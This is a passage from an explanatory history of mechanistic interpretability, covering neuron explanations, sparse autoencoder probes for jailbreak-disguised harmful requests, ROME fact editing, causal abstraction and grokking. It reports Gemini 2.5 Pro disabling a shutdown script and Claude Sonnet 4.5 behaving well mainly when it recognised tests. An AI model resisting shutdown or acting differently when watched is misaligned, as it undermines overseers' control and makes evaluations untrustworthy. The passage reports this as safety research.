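|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "films and entertainment" | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Predicted from "nouns" | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.54 |

The vaguer description loses marks for predicting activity on "Tuesday".

Just over 1,000 descriptions of real neurons scored at least 0.8, about one neuron in 300. A description that scores 0.7 accounts for roughly half of the variation in a neuron's activity, and 1.7% of neurons scored above that level. This is the percentage with which people compare Cammarata's recent figures. The scores came from a mixture of random passages and passages that activated the neuron strongly. On random passages alone, only about 0.2% of neurons scored above 0.7.

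A low score could mean that the neuron has no simple meaning, that GPT-4 described it badly, or that GPT-4 predicted badly from a good description. Human descriptions scored higher than GPT-4's, which is evidence for the second explanation. According to OpenAI's announcement of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, scores also rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its descriptions, or when a more capable model wrote them. But scores fell in larger subject models, which was a bad sign because the method was meant to scale.

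*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons were active on all and only the text that fitted GPT-4's descriptions of them. It also tested whether changing a neuron's activation made the model behave as if the described concept had changed. Even the descriptions with the best scores had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described, so, as with AlphaZero's probes, good predictions didn't show what the network used.

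### OpenAI after 2023

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the safety group they had led. By that December, the class notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) were calling OpenAI's interpretability team "departed but not forgotten". This was premature, since Leo Gao and Dan Mossing, who both co-wrote the neuron paper, kept publishing interpretability research from OpenAI.

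Gao led the work on the 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4, published in June 2024. A year later, Mossing and others used autoencoders to study why a model trained to give bad advice in one narrow area may start to misbehave generally. They compared the model's features before and after this training and found one, associated with toxic characters in the training data, that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. This is one of the better results for autoencoders because nobody had to specify the feature in advance.

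In November 2025, Gao, Mossing and colleagues returned to designing models that are easier to interpret, an aim Anthropic had given up. But they limited the connections between neurons instead of the number of neurons active at once. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand, so each neuron had only a few inputs and outputs.

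They trained these models on Python code and gave them simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many components as they could while keeping the error below a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model predicts the closing mark.

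This is close to the goal of the Circuits research, a complete account of a behaviour in terms of parts that people can understand. But the models were small and the tasks simple, and a sparse model needs far more compute to train and run than an ordinary one of the same ability. The researchers who trained the sparse models also began linking them to existing ordinary models, so that people could use the sparse model to interpret the ordinary one. Without such a link, or training that needs much less compute, the method explains only models that nobody would use for other purposes.

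### DeepMind puts its autoencoders to the test

Google DeepMind, formed when DeepMind merged with Google Brain in 2023, had meanwhile concentrated on autoencoders. In 2024 its interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, mainly aimed to scale them to larger models and do basic research on them. The team got the autoencoders to reconstruct activations more accurately, but couldn't say how much accuracy was enough or what it would make possible.

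Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore chose a task that would matter outside interpretability research. They tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They expected autoencoders to have an advantage because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should learn the real difference between harmful and harmless requests and cope better with unfamiliar prompts. A probe that uses all of a layer's activations might learn accidental differences between the examples instead.

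The team trained its probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections that used different jailbreaks. The test also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one asking only for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question. The score was the probability that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher value than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

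| What the probe used | Result |
|---|---|
| All activations in one layer | 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt, over 0.999 on new ones |
| One autoencoder feature | Much worse, even on the training prompts |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Almost perfect on familiar kinds of prompt, clearly worse on new ones |
| All activations as rebuilt by the autoencoder | 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompt, 0.048 lower on new ones |

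The result was the opposite of what the team had predicted. The last row suggests that this was partly because the autoencoder throws away some of the information a probe needs on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues drew cautious conclusions from this single task. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would struggle. The autoencoders also helped improve the probes they were compared with. One of the features that best separated the harmful and harmless training prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes.

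Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, that simpler methods could match the autoencoders' apparent advantages, including the ability to find accidental differences in data. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, two of them explain that their findings had become substantially more negative since an earlier report. Anthropic, however, found that autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology, where taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt helped.

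In March 2025 DeepMind's team announced that it would make basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, though it didn't give them up. The team no longer expected autoencoders to transform the field and thought other researchers had invested too much in them.

### The case for pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 the team extended this argument from autoencoders to the field's aim. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda argued that researchers should stop judging their work by how close it comes to a complete explanation. He proposed that they start from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, find a measurable task on today's models that resembles it, and use whatever method does best on that task.

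His main example came from Anthropic. In safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared never to misbehave, but it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. The researchers recorded its activations when it was told it was in a test and when it was told it was talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from its activations as it ran, it misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The method needed no features or circuits, and autoencoders did no better.

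The simplest way to investigate a model's behaviour may be to read its written reasoning and test changes to its prompt, without examining its internals. DeepMind's team did this to find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's reasoning suggested it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

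Nanda still saw a place for exploratory projects driven by curiosity, but his team aimed to check after about two weeks whether one had found anything that helped with a measurable task. He also thought autoencoders were still useful. He said they are good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but perform worse than simple methods once researchers know which concept they want to detect or change.

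Redwood reached much the same conclusion in late 2022. DeepMind's evidence is better because its team compared methods directly on a task that matters, after investing heavily in the method that performed worse.

The weak point is the choice of tasks, because a lie detector might do well on models that openly plan to lie and fail on one that deceives more subtly. The team acknowledged this risk and advised researchers to keep asking how a task might differ from the problem it represents. A probe also needs labelled examples, which may not exist for the most worrying behaviour. If a model tells people what they already believe, and they happen to be right, its answers look the same as an honest model's. Some researchers therefore think interpretability is most useful when no available data can distinguish these behaviours.

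### Two opposing cases

Gao defended full reverse engineering in an essay published within days of the team's announcement. He argued that researchers who understand a model's mechanisms can distinguish between explanations that fit its behaviour equally well, and that this understanding is more likely to carry over to future models than a technique that happens to work now. He also argued that researchers can measure progress by checking whether their circuits are getting smaller and more faithful.

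Another critic objected to planning research around its expected impact, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and that a field that drops any work that shows no benefit within weeks may miss similar discoveries. DeepMind's team agreed that some researchers should do basic science, though its members disagreed about how many. But it thought the field already had more of this work than it needed, because most researchers enjoy it.

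Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made the opposite criticism in May 2025. They thought the ambitious approach was mistaken from the start because neural networks are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists study without tracking individual molecules. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind would have to leave out nearly everything, starting with the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. If a short explanation could capture the whole model, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller one.

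Hendrycks and Hiscott supported their argument with a list of methods that had caused excitement and then disappointed, from saliency maps to autoencoders. They recommended a top-down approach that studies patterns of activity across many neurons representing concepts such as honesty. Hendrycks had helped develop this approach, known as representation engineering.

The compression argument is strong against a complete explanation that one person could grasp. It is weaker against an account of a single behaviour, which can be short even if the model is huge, and it doesn't rule out a long explanation that software stores and searches. The historical list is less convincing because it includes saliency maps, which Olah's approach was meant to improve on. In practice, Hendrycks and Nanda are closer than the article's title suggests, since subtracting a direction for "this is a test" is a top-down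 method.

So far, results on working models favour simple methods. The best evidence for Gao would be if researchers used a detailed account of a large model to predict a failure that probes, steering and ordinary testing had all missed. It would also help him if sparse circuits stayed small and accurate as models grew. If the circuits became unmanageable even in modest models, that would support Hendrycks and Hiscott's view of complexity. Nanda's position depends on whether success on today's tasks carries over to later models, which will take longer to find out.

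DeepMind reported some early evidence on that question in January 2026. Its researchers had been developing probes to catch misuse of Gemini, and found that existing designs worked poorly when they moved from short prompts to very long ones. New designs handled this better, and the results informed probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini. The team had hoped for this kind of practical success, but the work also shows that a near-perfect score on one set of unfamiliar prompts doesn't guarantee that a probe will work well on another.

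## University groups and the dispute over the name

A probe can find information that a network never uses, which was the main weakness of DeepMind's chess study. University researchers had encountered the same problem with language models, and by 2022 several groups were changing a model's activations to see which ones affected its output. Many of these researchers worked in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, and few called their work mechanistic interpretability.

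### Tracing a fact through a model

Kevin Meng at MIT and David Bau at Northeastern University studied where a language model stores facts, such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that compares three runs of the model.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researchers save all its activations.
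2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that stand for "The Space Needle", so the model can hardly tell which building the sentence is about.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one position in the text.

The score for that activation is

effect = P(Seattle, with noise and the activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise).

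*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for this sentence, the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1% in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 40%, that activation's effect would be 39.9 percentage points.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single activation could recover 8.7 of them. That activation was in layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject (the end of "Needle" in this example). Activations near the end of the sentence in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, since the model is about to give its answer there. The early site was a new finding, and most of its effect came from the MLPs, which recovered up to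 6.6 points at that position, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve information about a subject once the model has processed the subject's full name, and that attention heads in later layers move that information to the end of the sentence.

### Rewriting the fact

They tested this by trying to move the Space Needle to Paris. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a lookup table. The neurons' activations at the end of the name form a key k\*, and W turns the key into a value, Wk\*, which the MLP adds to the residual stream. The researchers first search for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing as little as possible what it predicts after "The Space Needle is a". They then change W so that k\* produces v\*. For any other key k, the new output is

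Wk + r(v\* − Wk\*), where r = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The matrix C records which keys are common in Wikipedia text and helps keep the edit from disturbing them. For the Space Needle, r is 1, so the output is exactly v\*. For a subject with an unrelated key, r is close to 0, so the output changes little. The edit is most likely to affect other subjects whose keys resemble the Space Needle's.

The tests used thousands of false statements. A good edit should still hold when the statement is reworded and should not affect similar subjects, so each figure below is the percentage of cases in which the edited model preferred the answer it should give.

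| Method, on GPT-2 XL | The new statement | The statement reworded | Similar subjects left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22 | 25 | 78 |
| Ordinary further training | 100 | 88 | 40 |
| Further training with a limit on weight changes | 99 | 49 | 70 |
| ROME | 100 | 96 | 75 |

After ROME changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as working with the physician Joseph Lister. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. However, ROME changed only one fact at a time, and only in one direction, because the model stored "the landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "the Space Needle is in Seattle." The edited model also produced plausible but made-up details that fit the new fact.

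### Where a fact is and where to change it

The success of ROME seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the model stores facts. Meng and colleagues had found that, on average, both tracing and editing pointed to the middle layers. Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing results for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Many of these facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that researchers usually edited, yet editing the usual layers still worked.

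The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well ROME worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Edits at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, worked very slightly worse on the facts that tracing located there.

ROME succeeds almost everywhere except in the last layer, which could leave tracing little to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Success varied more, but tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They suggest this is because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute.

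Causal tracing shows where a model carries a fact during a run, which is not necessarily the best place to change it. Hase and colleagues still credited tracing with showing that the end of the subject's name matters. But many interpretability papers had supported claims about what a component does by changing it and observing how the model's behaviour changed. This is weak evidence that they had found the right place if the same change would have worked elsewhere.

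Later results are mixed. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location in layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the prompt's wording, so tracing may not reliably identify a single layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing scores and editing success was 0.98 in one model but only 0.33 in the other. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) got better edits by looking for individual neurons than earlier methods did with causal tracing, though the model's text became somewhat less fluent. Knowing where a fact is stored may help with editing after all if the location is precise enough.

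### Causal abstraction

Causal tracing can show that an activation matters without showing what the network is calculating. Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts and others at Stanford had already proposed a way to test explanations of what a network calculates in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021). They start with a simple algorithm that might explain the network, match each of its intermediate steps to a place in the network, and make the same change to both. If the explanation is right, the algorithm and the network should always give the same output.

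Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. The proposed algorithm computes S = x + y and then adds z. Someone guesses that a group of neurons, L, holds S.

For the input (1, 2, 3), the answer is 6. The researcher also runs the algorithm on (4, 5, 6), for which S is 9. Replacing S with 9 in the first calculation gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then runs the network on (1, 2, 3), but replaces the activations of L with those from (4, 5, 6). If the network also gives 12, the guess has passed.

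One match proves little, though, because with these numbers the network would also give 12 if L held x + z or y + z and the rest of the network added the missing number. Taking L from (4, 7, 9) instead distinguishes between these possibilities.

| What L holds | Output with L from (4, 5, 6) | Output with L from (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 17 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 20 |
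| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

The full test therefore requires a match for every pair of inputs, here a million pairs. Large networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, a score for how closely the two outputs agree after such swaps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) defines the score so that 1 means the algorithm and the network respond identically to every swap.

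Geiger and colleagues applied the idea to BERT, a language model from Google. They had trained it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences were hard to judge because of how they combined words such as "every", "no" and "not every". BERT got 88% right, while an older type of network got 46%. The proposed algorithm first compares matching phrases in the two sentences and then combines the results. For most kinds of phrase, BERT behaved like the algorithm on a substantial share of 1,000 sampled examples, and the older network did so on a much smaller share.

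They also tested probes. For one kind of phrase, probes could detect the result of the comparison almost everywhere they looked, but swapping activations showed that BERT used that result in only a few of those places. This is stronger evidence against relying on probes than the general warning that correlation isn't causation.

The method's main weakness is that researchers have to think of the algorithm first. They also have to look in the right place, which is difficult if a step is spread over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) addressed the second problem by using training to find the right mixture of neurons, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the search to Alpaca, a much larger language model. The first paper also shows that a perfect match can be misleading. In one network, a representation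 that seemed to store whether one word implies another could, on closer study, be split into separate records of the two words.

Redwood's causal scrubbing, published in December 2022, is closely related. In the addition example, scrubbing would take L from an input with the same x + y, such as (2, 1, 9), and test whether the answer stays at 6. Causal abstraction also takes L from inputs with a different x + y and tests whether the answer changes to the predicted value. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes both methods, along with causal tracing, circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders, in one mathematical language.

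### Other groups

Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley had close ties to AI safety. Steinhardt co-authored the paper on the indirect-object circuit. In December 2022 his group published a way to look for what a model represents as true without using labelled examples. The method searches for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. At MIT, the physicist Max Tegmark's group studied how small networks learn, including "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to solve new ones.

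Mor Geva and Yonatan Belinkov came from NLP. Geva, now at Tel Aviv University, had shown in 2021 that MLPs can act as memories that match patterns in the text and return associated information, an idea that ROME built on. Belinkov, at the Technion, co-wrote the ROME paper. He had spent years studying probes and had written a review of their weaknesses.

### Two communities studying the same models

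Saphra and Wiegreffe, who wrote their history in 2024, came from the same NLP research community as Geva and Belinkov. Researchers in that community had been studying how language models work internally since about 2016, at first to find out what the models had learned about grammar. They examined individual neurons, attention patterns, and the information they could extract with probes. By 2018 they had a popular workshop of their own.

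Olah's approach was new in computer vision, but when Anthropic's team switched to language models in 2021, it entered a field where others were already pursuing similar goals with similar methods. Many of the researchers who followed came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, often drawn in by arguments that advanced AI might threaten humanity. They mostly shared their work on forums that NLP researchers didn't read, so for a while many people in NLP didn't know the other community existed.

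Saphra and Wiegreffe think this history explains why "mechanistic" now has four meanings, two technical and two cultural. The ROME paper shows how much these meanings differ.

| Meaning | What it includes | Does the ROME paper count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds cause and effect inside a network | Yes, because it changes activations and weights and measures the result |
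| Broad technical | Any research on a network's insides | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work by people from the community that grew up around AI safety | Doubtful |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes |

In the narrow cultural sense, whether a paper counts as mechanistic interpretability depends on who its lead authors are. The ROME paper doesn't fit neatly into either community, since Bau had earlier studied image networks, Belinkov came from NLP, and an AI alignment grant paid for part of the work. In his 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda credited activation patching to this paper and counted the technique as mechanistic, but classed ROME itself as non-mechanistic. He said that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. Conjecture's survey from the same year was less strict and discussed causal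 tracing together with Redwood's work as research grounded in causality.

The narrow technical meaning is the most useful because people can apply it to a paper without knowing who wrote it. It is close to the definition that Barez and colleagues use. Some researchers want to narrow it further, to explanations that follow a computation from input to output, but this would exclude most of the field's early results, including the account of induction heads, which describes only part of the path. In practice, usage has broadened instead. In their review *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) observe that people now often class probing as mechanistic, although it is older than the term and involves no intervention.

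### Did the newcomers rediscover old methods?

From about 2023, AI safety researchers published more at academic conferences, and NLP researchers began to complain publicly that the safety researchers ignored earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected some of the complaints. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Belinkov objected that a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on reading and controlling a model's representations failed to engage with about five years of research on the same topics. Hendrycks later became a prominent critic of mechanistic interpretability, so the complaint was about AI safety researchers in general, not just those working on mechanistic interpretability.

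Several of the examples are convincing. Nanda's guide credited activation patching to Meng and colleagues, but groups led by Jesse Vig and Geiger had each used it on neural networks in 2020. Sparse autoencoders came from decades of research on sparse coding, and NLP researchers had applied similar methods to word representations by 2018. The causal scrubbing team knew Geiger's research and thought their method was importantly different, but they forgot to cite that research when they announced the method.

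The most damaging case may be the need for random baselines, a lesson researchers had to learn twice. In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers found that some probing methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, so probing papers needed better controls. Several years later, Heap and colleagues made much the same point about autoencoders, after many papers had reported scores without comparing them with a random network.

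Other examples are weaker. A critic within AI safety argued that superposition was largely a new name for what an older literature calls entanglement. Another researcher replied that it is normal for two groups to study one idea under different names, and doubted that the older papers contained the same points or similar experiments.

The newcomers' defenders say that much of the earlier research examined what a model had learned about language, while the newcomers wanted to reverse engineer the whole computation and use the result to prevent disasters. The newcomers also claimed a higher standard of explanation, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report the argument that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight than earlier methods. The work on induction heads is the best evidence for this. NLP researchers had described what individual attention heads do, but Anthropic's team explained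 how heads in different layers work together, which Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge went beyond existing research.

However, the claim about standards is only partly right. Geiger and colleagues had published a demanding test of whether an algorithm explains a network six months before Anthropic's first paper on transformers. The newcomers' early explanations were not required to pass this test, and few of them would have passed it.

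Few people dispute that the newcomers brought energy to the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit them with making the whole field popular, and say that their enthusiasm should not be taken for granted. The newcomers did rediscover several techniques and repeat some of the mistakes people had made with them. But their most important findings were new, since nobody had described the induction mechanism before.

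### How far the communities have merged

The two groups now share most of their methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", the technique NLP researchers had accused people like him of reinventing. Many NLP researchers have adopted the word "mechanistic", partly because it attracts students and funders.

The author lists on two large reviews suggest that the merger is less complete socially. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has 29 authors. Six were at Apollo Research, and others were at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and smaller AI safety organisations. Bau, Geiger, Geva and Tegmark are also listed. Geiger and Geva came from NLP research, so the list includes people from both communities, but Belinkov, Saphra and Wiegreffe are not on it.

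The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has 27 authors, most of them at universities. They include Saphra and several others with a background in NLP, such as Geva, Yanai Elazar, Hassan Sajjad and Shay Cohen. One author lists Anthropic as an affiliation, and none lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Apollo or Goodfire. Only Geva and Stella Biderman, of the open research group EleutherAI, co-wrote both reviews.

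Lists like these partly reflect whom the lead authors know, so they are weak evidence about the field. The later survey's content is clearer evidence of a merger, because the history it gives begins decades before the Circuits articles and includes the early NLP research on probes and attention. Saphra, who had described the split two years earlier, co-authored a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety. The communities have largely agreed on a shared name and history, but their members still seem to write papers mostly with people they already knew.

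## Independent researchers and open tools

Some of the people who shaped mechanistic interpretability in 2022 worked for neither a laboratory nor a university. They could work independently because many of the field's basic questions needed little computing. GPT-2 was public, volunteers had released larger language models, and Google's Colab service ran notebooks (documents that combine text with working code) on its own machines for free. One person with a laptop could train a one-layer network or study the inner workings of GPT-2.

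### The logit lens

In August 2020 an anonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, found a simple way to watch a language model's prediction take shape. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) takes W_U, the matrix that turns a transformer's final list of numbers into scores for the next token, and applies it to the lists from earlier layers. Leaving aside a rescaling step,

scores after layer ℓ = W_U x_ℓ,

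where x_ℓ is the residual stream after that layer. Researchers call these scores logits, hence the name "logit lens". It works because every layer adds to the same running total, so W_U can often make sense of a half-finished one.

Given the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", GPT-2 first predicted "oreceptor" and changed to "oregressive" only in later layers. In another passage, it had to repeat the word "plasma" from an earlier, identical phrase, and the correct prediction appeared only in the very last layers. Sixteen months later, Elhage and colleagues described attention heads that do this kind of copying.

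nostalgebraist first concluded that the model discards its input after one layer. Two readers pointed out that the graphs compared each layer only with the final output. A comparison with the input showed a smaller jump, and the rare word "plasma" turned out to be strikingly well preserved.

A teaching chapter from David Bau's research group, Bau Lab, calls the post the first attempt to interpret the inside of a GPT-like model, though NLP researchers had already spent years studying other language models. The lens shows only what can be read as a guess about the next word. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also found that it gave implausible predictions for the open models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In one version of GPT-Neo, nothing was readable before layer 21. One reason for these failures is that a model may represent the same feature differently in different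 layers, so the tuned lens learns a separate translation for each layer.

### EleutherAI

The tuned lens came out of EleutherAI, a collective of volunteers who worked together on the chat service Discord. They wanted researchers outside the large companies to have models like GPT-3 to study. In February 2022 they released GPT-NeoX-20B, then the largest freely downloadable language model. By the end of the year it was tied for sixth largest. Since larger models were now available, EleutherAI no longer had to build them for others to use, and it put much of its effort into interpretability.

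EleutherAI's most useful release for interpretability research was Pythia, a family of models with up to about 13 billion parameters, which came out in December 2022. Stella Biderman started the project to study how models develop during training and how this changes with size. EleutherAI had earlier offered partly trained copies of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, but received no serious requests. By contrast, two papers cited Pythia within a week, and both Cunningham and colleagues and Heap and colleagues later tested sparse autoencoders on it.

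EleutherAI also helped people working alone find colleagues. Its interpretability reading group invited authors to present their papers, and by early 2023 nearly a dozen people were writing papers through its interpretability channels. One such project was the tuned lens, which Biderman, nostalgebraist and Igor Ostrovsky worked on in early 2022. It stalled when Ostrovsky started a company and the others were busy, and Nora Belrose later picked it up and finished it.

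### Neel Nanda leaves Anthropic

Nanda graduated in mathematics from Cambridge in 2020 and nearly went into finance. Instead he did three internships in a year, at the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He says in The Inside View's 2023 interview, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, that nothing he did in those internships really clicked. He then worked under Chris Olah at Anthropic, where he helped write the 2021 framework for transformers.

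Nanda had left Anthropic a few months before August 2022, as he wrote in his blog post *Interlude*. He had taken time off and started investigating grokking, the delayed learning that Tegmark's group also studied. He thought it was an obvious subject for mechanistic interpretability that nobody had tried. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) published the first results that August in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. Tom Lieberum had reduced the problem to a one-layer transformer and noticed regular waves in its activations, and Nanda worked out what they were for.

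*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) has five authors. Three listed no affiliation, and the other two, Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt, were at Berkeley. When Nanda recorded an interview for the podcast AXRP, released in February 2023, he was still independent but about to join DeepMind's language model interpretability team.

### Addition on a circle

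The network learns to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. It has four attention heads and 512 neurons, and trains on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon gets all of the training pairs right but does badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rises to nearly 100%.

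Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network represents numbers as angles. If 113 points are evenly spaced around a circle, adding a number means rotating by that many points, and going past the starting point subtracts 113. The network uses several such circles. On each, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie.

1. The embedding, which turns each token into a list of numbers, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
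2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the position of the sum:
 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights score every candidate answer c by
 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
 This is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 for every other candidate.

The second step is the hard one, because it requires multiplication and neurons only add up their inputs. Nanda and Lieberum noticed that ReLU makes a rough product possible:

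ReLU(0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb)) ≈ 0.71 + 0.70cos(wa) + 0.70cos(wb) + 0.43cos(wa)cos(wb).

The last term is the product the network needs, and the output weights cancel the unwanted ones.

A single circle scores the right answer only slightly higher than the next-best answers. This network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table gives the scores for 100 + 50 if all five count equally.

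| Candidate | Score with k = 14 alone | Score with all five |
|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 45 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.994 | 2.59 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −1.97 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 53 does, so the correct one now wins easily.

The evidence for this account is unusually strong. The embedding made significant use of only six of the 56 possible values of k, and later parts of the network did not use one of those six. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the output scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula involving one value of k.

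The researchers then removed each of the five frequencies from the output in turn, and each removal seriously damaged performance. Keeping only the five reduced the loss by 70%. Unlike in Redwood's tests on language models, the part outside the explanation was making the network slightly worse. When the researchers deleted the ten directions that the output weights use from the neurons (a sine and a cosine for each frequency), the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that uniform guessing would give.

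### Progress before the jump

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it in copies of the network saved during training, using two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the circle method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on them.

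| Passes through the data | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400: memorisation | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400: circuit formation | Still high | Begins to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000: cleanup | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 passes, then, the network was building the general method while its test results showed almost no sign of it. This rules out one explanation, that training moves at random among solutions that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalises. The researchers' explanation relies on weight decay, a setting that keeps shrinking the weights during training. The circle method needs smaller weights than a memorised table, so weight decay favours it and eventually removes the table. Until then, the remains of the table cause wrong answers on unseen pairs. Without weight decay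 or something similar, these networks did not grok.

Grokking also depends on the amount of training data. With enough examples, performance on training and unseen pairs improves together, and with very few the network only memorises. Nanda and Lieberum also produced grokking in five-digit addition by training on 700 of the 10 billion possible pairs, so it doesn't require the network to see a large share of the possible cases.

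### How far the result reaches

The study shows that a sudden change in behaviour can have a gradual, measurable cause, but it doesn't provide a warning system for language models. The two measures depend on the five frequencies, which vary between training runs, so the researchers could calculate the measures only after training had finished. They also acknowledged that they could not predict when the jump would happen. The network did one task with one circuit, and analysing even that took a lot of manual work.

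The mathematics doesn't transfer easily either. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which Nanda wrote with Bilal Chughtai and Lawrence Chan, extended the analysis from modular addition to other group operations. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that other kinds of modular arithmetic don't always have a neat algorithm. It had to use different measures of progress for addition and multiplication.

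Nanda thinks people overrate the specific algorithm. In a review he later added to *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, he says the work's main value was to prove that researchers could recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network, and he admits that some details of the algorithm remain unexplained. His assessment seems right. Few other results in the field are as complete, but this task was well defined enough to have a complete answer.

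### TransformerLens

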